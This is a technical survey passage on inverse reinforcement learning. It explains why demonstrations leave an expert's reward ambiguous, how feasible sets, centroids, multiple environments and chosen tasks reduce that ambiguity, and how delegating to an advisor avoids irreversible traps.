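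These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, which it could do well even if the weights didn't reflect what the drivers cared about. Adding the same amount to every route's cost doesn't change the predictions, and different weights can give identical route costs. In the taxi model, every mile counts once under road type and once under speed, so adding a fixed amount to all the road-type costs and subtracting it from all the speed costs would leave every prediction unchanged. Maximum entropy determines how the learner should behave, but not necessarily what the reward is.

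The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment. This penalty is the same at every step, but we can infer it from the data here because routes have different numbers of segments.

Economists have long had a similar problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result on potentials to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Economists often solve this problem by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state. If that action is stay, the two-state example has a reward of 1 for moving in A and −1 for moving in B. If it is move, the rewards are −1/3 for staying in A and 1/3 for staying in B. Both versions fit the expert perfectly, but neither looks much like the original rewards.

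*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead picks a least-squares reward, weighting states by how often the expert visits them in the long run. This reward is a definite target for estimation, but it is not necessarily the expert's actual reward.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can avoid choosing one reward arbitrarily by keeping the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits this approach to Metelli and colleagues (2021, 2023) and also defines the set for an imperfect expert whose shortfall lies within a known range. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a learner that has only a fixed dataset and so has to estimate both the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. Errors in either estimate can change which rewards the set contains.

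*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes their scale. If the expert is optimal, the set of rewards consistent with its behaviour is then a polytope, a region with flat sides that linear inequalities describe exactly. The requirement rules out zero reward everywhere but still allows an equal positive reward everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

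In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give each possible reward a probability. A learner can then judge one reward more likely than another. But if two rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior, however much the learner observes.

### Averaging over the set

The learner eventually has to act, possibly in a new environment, and the rewards in the set may lead to different policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three approaches. First, the learner can plan for any reward in the set and hope it is the right one, but this often fails in practice. Second, it can minimise its worst possible loss over the set, which may be too cautious and is usually hard to compute. Third, it can minimise its average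 loss over the set.

Minimising the average loss is easy once the learner has the average reward, or centroid. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the centroid.

The average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others before the expert has done anything. They instead limit the values of states and how much worse each action can be than the best one. Every deterministic policy then has an equal share of the possible rewards, at least in the environment where the expert acted.

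With these limits, the centroid has a simple form after a change of units. In the states an optimal expert visits, it is 1 for the action the expert takes and 0 for the others. In states the expert never visits, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π(a|s). Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward, apart from the factor λ. An expert with this reward could ignore the future and still behave the same way.

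The centroid therefore rewards the learner for repeating the expert's actions. This works in the expert's own environment, where Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy for the centroid is also optimal under the true reward. They also tried a 10 by 10 grid in which the arrow actions had the opposite effect, and the learner still tried to replay the expert's actions, much as an imitator would.

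If someone swaps the wiring of the two buttons in the two-state example, the button marked "move" keeps the agent where it is. The centroid still gives a reward of 1 for pressing "move" in A, so a learner that starts there keeps pressing it and never reaches B. This is consistent with the theory, because the expert's behaviour also fits rewards for pressing particular buttons, so the feasible set includes them. Someone who knows that the expert cares about places rather than buttons should put that knowledge into the prior.

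Lazzati and Metelli also bound the number of recordings the learner needs. For an optimal expert, the learner finds the exact centroid with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recordings N satisfies

N ≥ log(n_E/δ) / p

where n_E is the number of states the expert visits and p is the chance that one recording includes the rarest of them. The recordings must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. The learner only needs to see each state once, because a deterministic expert always does the same thing there. With 50 states, a rarest state that appears in one recording in 20, and δ = 0.05, it needs 139 recordings.

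For a soft-optimal expert, the learner has to estimate probabilities, and the bound becomes

N ≥ 16 log²(4nk/δ) / (p ε² π_min)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in log π(a|s) and π_min is a lower bound on the probability of any action. With the same 50 states, five actions, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.05, this is about 63 million recordings. The bound is surely pessimistic, but its dependence on π_min has a real cause. The costliest mistakes would tell the learner most about what to avoid, but they are the ones a soft-optimal expert makes least often.

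### When the ambiguity matters

Often the learner doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Under a precise test from Skalse and Abate, the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result in the intended use.

Data from a soft-optimal expert are enough to rank all policies in the expert's own environment, because shaping and redistribution do not change the ranking. The same is true of data from an expert who applies the exponential rule to ordinary action values, without the bonus for unpredictability.

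Demonstrations from an optimal expert may identify the best policy, but they almost always fail to show which of two flawed policies is better. This would matter to a robot that can't carry out the expert's policy and has to choose between alternatives.

Finding all the optimal policies is a less demanding use, but an optimal expert's data suffice for it only if the learner sees every optimal action in every state. If the expert always breaks ties in the same way, the learner can't tell whether the other actions are worse or equally good. Ng and Russell's condition allows for such ties, so it never excludes zero reward.

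Under all three models of the expert, the data fail the test if the learner will use the reward with a different discount factor. For example, the shaped rewards in the table lead to the right policy at a discount factor of 0.5, but below 1/3 the best policy for them is to stay in A and move in B, the opposite of what the expert would want. With a potential of 100 for A instead of 2, the reversal happens at about 0.495, so even a reward that fits the expert perfectly can lead to the wrong policy after a tiny change in the discount factor.

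Skalse and Abate prove this for any environment where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. If the discount factor changes even slightly, rewards that fit the data equally well may be as far apart as the scale allows. The same is true if the transition probabilities change in even one state, because a reward for something that never happened in the old environment may matter in the new one.

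These results allow for every possible reward, but a justified restriction on the reward can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one soft-optimal expert is enough to identify a reward that doesn't depend on the action. The two-state example meets these conditions. If both actions in a state must have the same reward, the 62% figure implies that the reward for acting in B is exactly 1 higher than for acting in A, and only a constant added to both rewards remains unknown.

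## Whether low regret shows that the objective has been found

Low regret alone does not show that a learner has found the expert's objective. Depending on the loss, it may show that the learner acts as well as the expert or that it predicts the expert's actions well. Identifying the objective requires further assumptions about how the expert chooses, which rewards are possible, and which situations the learner sees.

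### Three different errors

Regret in performance is the reward the learner loses, measured by the expert's objective, when it acts on what it has learned. Regret in prediction is how much worse the learner predicts the expert's actions than the best predictor in some class, usually under the logarithmic loss. Error in the reward is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, excluding differences the author has chosen to ignore.

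In the earlier menu example, the expert's weights were (0.6, 0.4). Repeating the menu {(1, 0), (0, 2)} added no regret and did not correct the learner's estimate, which stayed at (0.65, 0.35). On the menu {(1, 0), (0, 1.7)}, the learner values the two actions at 0.65 and 0.595 and picks the first. Their true values are 0.6 and 0.68, so this choice loses 0.08.

Even the update after this mistake moves the estimate further from the true weights, (0.6, 0.4). Another step of the same size takes it to (0.515, 0.485), which gives the right choice on both menus. Together, the two menus show only that the first weight is below about 0.63.

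A learner can also match the expert's performance exactly while predicting the expert's actions poorly. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one state and two actions that have identical features. The expert takes each action half the time, while the learner always takes the second and so gives the first no probability. Every reward in the class still assigns the two policies the same value.

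The right reward, with the right model of how the expert chooses, gives good predictions, and good predictions of whole runs give good performance. These implications do not hold in reverse. For example, the shaped rewards in the two-state example predicted the expert perfectly and were still wrong.

### Predicting an expert who hasn't finished

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) proves a regret bound for a learner that updates its reward estimate after every action of a single, unfinished demonstration. One of the paper's examples is working out an armed attacker's destination early enough to evacuate people.

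After each action, the learner makes one small update to its policy and one to its reward weights. For the reward update, it takes the expert's path so far, lets its own policy complete it, and compares the result with a run in which its policy acted from the start. Comparing only the two opening stretches works badly because it ignores what the expert might be preparing for.

The loss at step t, with c setting the strength of the penalty, is

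γ^t × [ −log π_w(a_t | s_t) + (c/2)‖w − w̄‖² ]

The first term is small if the soft-optimal policy for the weights w gave the expert's action a high probability. The second term penalises departures from w̄, a prior the learner gets from related tasks. The comparator is the single w with the lowest expected total loss. For linear rewards, the regret is at most of order log T.

This is regret in prediction, with a penalty added. The true reward affects it only through the expert's actions. If two weight vectors predict the same actions, the loss is lower for the one nearer the prior, and that one may not be the expert's.

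The bound is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because the loss is discounted. With γ = 0.99, the thousandth action counts about 1/23,000 as much as the first. If there are finitely many actions and the loss before discounting never exceeds b, an estimate that never changes has a total loss of at most b/(1 − γ), or 100b, however long the demonstration lasts. A log T bound grows without limit as T increases, so a learner could satisfy it without learning anything.

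The experiments are better evidence. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with an unknown target speed, the learner performed about as well as the expert after seeing 400 of 1,000 steps. Without the prior, which came from 50 related tasks, it needed more than 900. In a simulation with real share prices, the learner matched an investor's results after 140 of 252 trading days. Both tests measure performance, and the results clearly depended heavily on the prior. In the simulated attack, a map of the learned reward showed where the attacker's goal was by step 80 of 140, which is closer to a test of the reward itself.

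### Reading the imitation game from the other side

The games behind MWAL and OAL produce a sequence of policies and a sequence of rewards. The performance guarantees apply to the average of the policies. One can also average the rewards and treat the result as an estimate of the expert's objective.

Let L(w, π) be how much better policy π does than the expert under weights w. The policy player tries to make this lead large, and the reward player tries to make it small. Let ε_fit be the expert's shortfall from the best policy under whichever admissible reward makes that shortfall smallest. If w̄ is the average of the weights over K rounds, then

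max over π of L(w̄, π) ≤ (1/K) Σ L(w_k, π_k) + Reg_π/K ≤ ε_fit + (Reg_π + Reg_w)/K

The first step holds because L is linear in w, so a policy's lead under w̄ is the average of its leads across rounds, and no fixed policy can beat the policies played by more than the policy player's regret. The second step holds because the reward player could have used the best-fitting reward in every round, and no policy leads the expert by more than ε_fit under that reward.

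So if both players have low regret, the expert is close to optimal under w̄, or as close as the class of rewards allows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this with entropy regularisation.

This doesn't yet make w̄ a good estimate of the objective. If the class includes a reward of zero, the reward player can choose it, which makes every policy optimal. Excluding zero isn't enough. In the game of speed and safety, the weights 8/15 and 7/15 satisfy the guarantee exactly because they minimize the expert's shortfall, at 0.08. But the more reckless expert led to the same weights. Neither expert was optimal for any admissible weights, so the class of rewards did not fit them.

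Entropy regularisation rules out the trivial answer. If policies also earn λ times their entropy, each reward has only one optimal policy, and Renard and colleagues use the fact that

expert's shortfall under w̄ = λ × KL(expert's choices ‖ choices predicted from w̄)

where the KL divergence is a discounted total over the states the expert visits. The formula turns the guarantee into one about prediction, because the expert can be nearly optimal under w̄ only if w̄ predicts the expert well.

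The algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. It finds a reward under which the expert's expected shortfall is at most about ε_fit + ε, using on the order of 1/ε² simulated steps. Predicting the expert's action probabilities to within ε in every state takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, even if the class fits perfectly, because the KL divergence controls only the square of the prediction error. This also requires the expert to visit every state. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping would still pass both tests, low shortfall and accurate prediction.

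### How fast the weights converge

For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show when good prediction also gives accurate weights. Their learner minimises the expert's shortfall, with entropy included, using n recordings. Let ŵ be its estimate and w* the weights it would choose with unlimited recordings. They measure the squared error as

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how strongly the predicted behaviour responds to small changes in the weights.

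H gives zero length to any change in the weights that has no effect on behaviour, such as the offsetting changes to road-type and speed costs in the taxi model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions of these changes are the same whatever the weights are. Their main theorem assumes that there are no such directions, so one has to remove any that exist before applying it.

Once n is large enough, the squared error is at most of order 1/n with high probability. The constant is an "effective dimension", which equals λ times the number of features when transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class.

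Error measured with H does not reflect how many recordings it takes to estimate the rewards themselves. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by g, and λ = 1. Then H is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the worse action, and for a large number n of recordings the typical squared error in the estimate of g is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). If g is 0.5, estimating it to within about 0.1 takes roughly 430 recordings. If g is 10, the expert picks the worse action about once in 22,000 times, and the same accuracy takes about 2.2 million recordings. The error measured with H shrinks equally fast in both cases.

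Having only n recordings adds a linear term to the loss, whose slope is the error in the estimate of the expert's average feature totals. This term moves the minimum of the loss, as tilting a bowl moves its lowest point. The shift is proportional to the slope, and smaller if the loss is steeply curved. The slope comes from an average over n independent recordings, so its square shrinks like 1/n, and so does the squared error in the weights. The harder part is to show that the curvature doesn't change much near w*. This follows from a bound on the third derivatives of the loss in terms of the second.

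The same argument gives a tighter bound on prediction error. Near its minimum at w*, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from w*, so the extra KL divergence from using ŵ instead of w* also falls like 1/n. Earlier bounds on the corresponding loss fell like 1/√n.

When transitions are deterministic and the class fits the expert, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the learner knows the true weights to within a tiny neighbourhood, for large n some weights in that neighbourhood give it a squared error of at least order λd/n with probability one half, where d is the number of features.

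With random transitions, the upper bound can be larger than this. Maximum likelihood might do better, but its loss is no longer always convex. In a small example, the average of two sets of weights fits a recording worse than either set, so a learner that takes small steps to reduce its loss may get stuck. It remains open whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast enough to run in this case.

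The theorem covers experts who are not soft-optimal for any reward in the class. For these experts, however, w* is only the best fit, and there may be no true weights for it to match. The work includes no experiments.

Guaranteeing performance requires much weaker assumptions than recovering the reward weights. If the true reward is in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's shortfall by λ times the largest difference in entropy between two policies, plus twice the error in estimating the expert's value. The bound holds even if some changes to the weights cannot be detected from the demonstrations, and it still holds at λ = 0, where the theorem about the weights no longer applies.

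### When the agent under observation is still learning

In all these results, the regret is that of the system doing the inferring. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer when the agent it watches, the novice, is itself a learner, like the film viewer in the earlier example. The novice sees its own rewards, while the observer sees only the novice's actions and estimates the reward in every round.

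They consider two kinds of novice. The first has total regret of at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The second makes soft-optimal choices based on its own estimate of the reward, which converges to the true reward. The table gives the observer's total error over T rounds.

| What the observer gets wrong | No-regret novice | Novice converging to soft-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the action its estimate ranks first | At most 1 + f(T); with states, number of states + f(T) | Open; would follow from the conjectures below |
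| Soft-optimal policy for the true reward, by KL divergence | Linear in T in the worst case | Open; conjectured to be of order √T |
| Reward, or action values if there are states | Linear in T in the worst case | Sublinear, counting only from when the novice has tried every action |

The first bound has a short proof. In each round, the observer estimates a reward of 1 for the novice's previous action and 0 for every other action. Acting on this estimate means copying the novice one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's shortfall is therefore the novice's regret plus at most 1 for the first round. Yet the observer has learned almost nothing about the novice's tastes. For example, after the novice chooses a thriller, the observer estimates a reward of 1 for thrillers and 0 for all other films.

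With several states, the observer copies the novice's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the single-state proof also works here but don't write it out. This case probably needs its own argument, because the observer's policy might visit different states from the novice's.

The linear lower bound comes from a novice who takes the first action in every round. With two actions, this novice has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0), and also none if they are (0.5, 0.5). The observer sees the same actions in both cases, and its estimate can't be close to both rewards, so for one of them its error averages at least 0.35 per round, half the distance between the two. The two rewards also have different soft-optimal policies, so the KL error grows linearly for the same reason. In this example, the error in the reward never shrinks, even though the novice performs perfectly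 and the observer can predict every action after the first round.

A soft-optimal novice reveals more because it keeps taking every action. The observer counts how often the novice has taken each action and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies, which gives λ log p_t(a) plus a constant, where p_t(a) is the share of rounds spent on action a. To fix the constant, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer knows the sum of the rewards. From the round when the novice has tried everything, the total error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

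Σ (1/κ_t) × [ 2λ √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ]

Here f bounds the total error in the novice's own estimates, |A| is the number of actions, and κ_t is the smallest probability of any action under either the observed frequencies or the true reward. The first term accounts for chance variation in the frequencies. The second arises because the early choices reflect the novice's misconceptions. If f grows like √T and κ_t stays bounded away from zero, the bound grows like √(T log T).

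The bound is loose when the observer sees few rounds. With two actions whose rewards differ by 0.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term averages about 0.55 per round over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the difference the observer is trying to measure. Over a million rounds, it averages about 0.06.

The version with states estimates action values and gives less weight to states the novice rarely visits. It assumes that the observer knows the sum of the action values in every state. This assumption is strong because it removes the ambiguity that a soft-optimal policy normally leaves.

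Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm keeps the total KL error for a soft-optimal novice to order √(|A|T)/λ. If there are several states, the conjectured bound is √T/λ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Unlike the proven bound, these bounds would not get worse when some action is very rare. They also show that a small KL error implies a small loss from acting on the estimate. Their proof seems to give a slower rate than they state, though still a sublinear one.

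This also applies to an observer that needs only one estimate rather than one in every round. It can pick a round at random and use that round's estimate, with the same expected error.

The soft-optimal novice is informative partly because it never stops making mistakes. In the example with two actions, it goes on losing about 0.19 per round for ever, so its own regret is linear. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, had already found a trade-off of this kind for bandits, which are repeated choices among options with random rewards. If the novice tries a worse option n times on average, no observer can guarantee an expected error in that option's reward below

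(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

even if it knows the novice's algorithm. With two options, the novice's regret is n times the difference between them, so the less regret the novice has, the less accurately anyone can infer the rewards from its actions. Standard algorithms try a bad option only about log T times. Watching for a million rounds instead of a thousand then lowers the bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

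Trying the options many times isn't sufficient either. Guo and colleagues describe a novice that chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the option with the best average. This novice is a no-regret learner, but its actions show at most which option it preferred, not by how much.

An observer can do much better if it knows that the novice's rule depends on the size of the difference. One such rule drops an option once its average reward falls below the best by more than a threshold, which shrinks as the trials accumulate. If a novice with 10,000 rounds drops an option after 1,000 trials of each, the observer can calculate a difference of about 0.27. Guo and colleagues prove that estimates based on this rule, and on another that favours options with uncertain rewards, converge to the true differences at the best possible rate.

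In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the novice's current, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the rewards. Their novice picks each option with a probability that depends on the option's estimated reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. An observer that knows this rule, the novice's prior uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can use the probabilities to infer how much the novice believes the options' rewards differ.

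This works only while the novice is undecided. Suppose there are two options, the novice's uncertainty about each is 0.1, and the rule uses the normal distribution. If the novice picks the better option 70% of the time, its estimates of the two options differ by about 0.105, and misjudging the 70% as 70.9% changes the inferred difference to 0.110. If the novice picks the better option 99% of the time, misjudging that as 99.9% changes the inferred difference from 0.47 to 0.62. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only rounds in which the novice picks an option other than its usual favourite and both options have at least a set minimum probability.

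## What more tasks, more environments and questions to the expert add

The two-state example shows how an error in an inferred reward can start to matter when the learner leaves the setting where the expert taught it. The expert earned 1 for acting in B and 0 for acting in A, and a shaped version of this reward led to the same behaviour. Now suppose the move from A to B succeeds only 40% of the time, a failed attempt leaves the agent in A, and everything else stays the same.

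Trying to move is still the right choice in A. Being in B is worth 2, so the true value v of trying until it works satisfies v = 0.5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × v), which gives v = 4/7. But the shaped reward is −2 for each attempt to move and −1 for each step spent staying in A. The shaped return is therefore −16/7 for trying until it works and −2 for staying forever, so the learner stays in A and gets a true return of 0.

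This is consistent with the theorem that shaping is harmless whatever the transition probabilities are, because that theorem covers rewards that depend on where the agent ends up. Under such a reward, the penalty would be 1 for a failed attempt and 2 for a successful one, an average of 1.4, and the learner would keep trying. But the learner inferred a single number for moving in A, in a world where moves never failed, so it can't work out separate values for failure and success. It goes wrong whenever the chance of success is below 50%. If A had a potential of 100 instead of 2, it would go wrong below about 98%.

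So a learner can do without the true reward if nothing changes, and sometimes if the change is small. But to perform perfectly after every possible small change, a learner with a soft-optimal expert needs the true reward up to an added constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) recount this earlier result of theirs in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cao and colleagues cite a similar worry from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

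### Watching experts in two environments

With λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert in the changed world tries to move in about 56% of its visits to A, while the shaped reward predicts 43%. About 60 visits would usually be enough to reveal the error.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two soft-optimal experts have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. One policy gives an expression for the reward that contains the expert's unknown value function, and any value function fits. The second policy gives another expression for the same reward, with its own unknown value function, so the learner can set the two equal. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

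In the two-state example, if two rewards each fit both experts, their difference in each world must have the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v. Staying has the same effect in both worlds, so v must be the same in both. For moving from A, the difference is v(A) − 0.5v(B) in the original world and 0.7v(A) − 0.2v(B) in the changed one. These must be equal, so v(A) = v(B), and the two rewards differ by a constant.

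Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a test that a computer can run. For each environment i, they stack the matrices I − γ_i T_a for all actions a, where T_a contains the transition probabilities under action a. They then put the two stacks side by side. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank

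2n − 1

The two-state example passes, with a rank of 3. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, also pass.

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. This works under the same condition that lets a single expert reveal a reward that doesn't depend on the action, and the original two-state world meets that condition.

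The test always fails if the environment contains something that changes entirely by itself, such as the weather. A sailor may love sunshine but can't affect it, so we won't learn this preference from sailing behaviour, however many sailors we watch. Not knowing it is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond anyone's control.

For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also ask the more modest question of whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to the right policy in one particular new environment. This is true exactly when observing another expert in that environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a grid with 400 states and changing winds, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to act optimally under any other wind pattern, though no number of experts could identify the reward. They conjecture that four experts were enough because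 of the number of wind directions.

Their other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. Even so, the investment choices of two firms facing mild fluctuations were enough to predict how a firm would invest when fluctuations were at least 15 times as large. Once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, it could recover all three weights exactly.

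### Environments that are too alike

A rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. If moves from A succeed 99% of the time instead of 40%, the two-state example still passes. But the expert is then predicted to move on 62.2% of visits to A under the true reward and 62.0% under the shaped one, so telling the two rewards apart would take roughly 350,000 visits.

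Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the expert wants to be in one of two states, and the learner infers exactly the opposite reward. Actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other, so both experts look nearly optimal under the reversed reward. The pair of environments still passes the rank test. In a third environment, the agent can decide whether to leave the good state. With their settings, an expert would leave on 34% of visits, and a learner with the reversed reward would leave on 64%.

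They propose measuring how different two environments are by an angle. For each environment, the reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and the angle is measured between these subspaces. Every such subspace includes adding a constant to the reward. In a world with two states, setting constants aside leaves a single line, so the measure is the angle between two lines. With more states, it is the second principal angle, which is the smallest angle left after removing the shared constant direction. The angle between the original two-state world and the one with a 40% success rate is about 10 degrees, while with a 99% success rate it is 0.14 degrees. The rank test doesn't distinguish these cases because it only checks that the angle isn't zero.

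Suppose the two experts fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, each in its own environment. The learner's shortfall under the true reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, is then at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that relate differences in reward to differences in performance. Going from 10 degrees to 0.14 makes the bound about 5,000 times worse.

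A companion result shows that a reward learned from only one expert transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle from the expert's environment is small. The practical advice is therefore to demonstrate in environments that are far apart or, if that isn't possible, to use the learner in environments close to the one where it was taught.

The constants in the explicit bound are enormous. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, rewards of up to 1 and λ = 1, two of the factors alone multiply to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient for the worst case and may be far from necessary.

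Their experiment used a windy grid, in which one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They varied the wind from negligible to constant and collected between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds produced a larger angle and a more accurate learned reward. The learned reward also worked better in two new settings, a south wind and a windless grid with the effects of the actions swapped. The second test is demanding because a learner that only repeats the expert's actions would fail it. This is good evidence that the angle matters, though from a single kind of environment.

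*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward too ambiguous for another. The remaining ambiguity depends on how many different combinations of features the agent can produce in the first environment.

A learner that can choose its environments should therefore choose them carefully. Amin and Singh showed that when a learner is restricted to a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to soft-optimal experts and gives the first bounds on how many demonstrations such a learner needs to infer a transferable reward.

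### Correcting only the surprises

Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks, and demonstrating each one would take a person a lot of time. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as an online game. In task t the person's reward is θ + R_t. The learner knows R_t, which describes the task, while θ is hidden and the same in every task. For a self-driving car, R_t might reward parallel parking, and θ would cover courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars.

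Each round goes as follows:

1. A task arrives, with known transitions and a known task reward.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares it with the best policy under θ + R_t. If it falls short by no more than ε, the round ends.
4. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

The learner aims to make few mistakes over any sequence of tasks, including one chosen by an adversary. The problem is similar to choosing from menus, where every possible policy is an item. The main difference is that the person stays silent unless the learner's choice was clearly bad.

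Amin and colleagues' learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every θ not yet ruled out. The learner acts as if the centre c were the true θ. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy beats the learner's under θ + R_t but not under c + R_t. The true θ must therefore lie on one side of a plane through c. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side and replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the remaining half.

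With d hidden weights, each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove any θ within ε/2 of the truth, so the volume can't shrink for ever. It follows that

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

however many tasks arrive. For ten weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065.

No learner can guarantee fewer than order d ln(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary can go through the weights one at a time, asking whether each is above the middle of the range still possible for it. Any learner gets about half of these questions wrong, and each answer only halves the range.

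Much of the gap between the two bounds comes from using ellipsoids. Gollapudi and colleagues' method for menus instead cuts through the centroid of the remaining region. Doing the same in the example lowers the bound from 1,065 to about 80, but centroids are much harder to compute.

The ellipsoid method can also work with single runs instead of complete policies. The expert then starts the demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state and would then be irrelevant to the mistake. A single run is noisy, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

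### Why few mistakes still don't identify the reward

The mistake bound is an upper limit, and a learner that has made three mistakes may still make a thousand more. As with a repeated menu, one demonstration may be enough for the learner to get a daily task right every time, while θ remains almost completely unknown.

Amin and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate is within ε of the true weights once no possible task could cause another mistake. But the learner can't bring this about when someone else picks the tasks, and a long run without corrections doesn't show that the learner has reached that point.

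A learner does far better if it can choose the tasks. It can use a simple environment in which the expert starts in a random state and either stays there or goes to a reference state whose reward is zero. The expert stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner can adjust the known R(s) to search for the value at which the expert switches between staying and leaving. Each demonstration covers every state, so it halves the remaining range for all of them at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations are enough to determine θ(s) to within 0.01 for every state, regardless of the number of states.

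This works even though the expert never makes a mistake, because the known task rewards provide a scale for how much better one option is than the other.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner can choose only the task reward. The learner can then identify the person's objective if the available policies differ enough in every direction of the feature space. If all the policies produce the same amount of some feature, the learner cannot find out how much the person cares about it, whatever task reward it chooses.

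### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Waiting for a correction works for parking, but not when the first mistake is fatal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why ordinary regret bounds don't help. In one environment, one action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in and can't ask anyone must suffer regret that grows linearly in at least one of them. Most theories avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner can start again.

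Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner hand over any step to an advisor instead. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, while the learner knows neither and cannot restart. Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the learner keeps a list of hypotheses, but these cover the environment and the reward as well as the advisor. It acts alone when some action has a small enough expected long-term loss, and otherwise it delegates. If the true hypothesis is on the list and the advisor is good enough, the learner gets nearly all the achievable value over a long horizon. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) bounds the regret over n steps by O(n^(2/3)).

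An example in the comments on the post has three actions. One leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The advisor almost never enters the trap but is only slightly more likely to take the good action than the worthless one, so delegating every step would earn about half the possible reward. The learner instead delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action from then on.

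The exponent 2/3 comes from how many observations this takes. Over a horizon of n steps, the theorem allows the advisor's preference for the good action to be as weak as roughly n^(−1/3), and a difference of that size takes about n^(2/3) observations to detect. For a million steps, the difference is about 1% and the learner delegates around 10,000 times, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't need to find out how much worse the other actions are.

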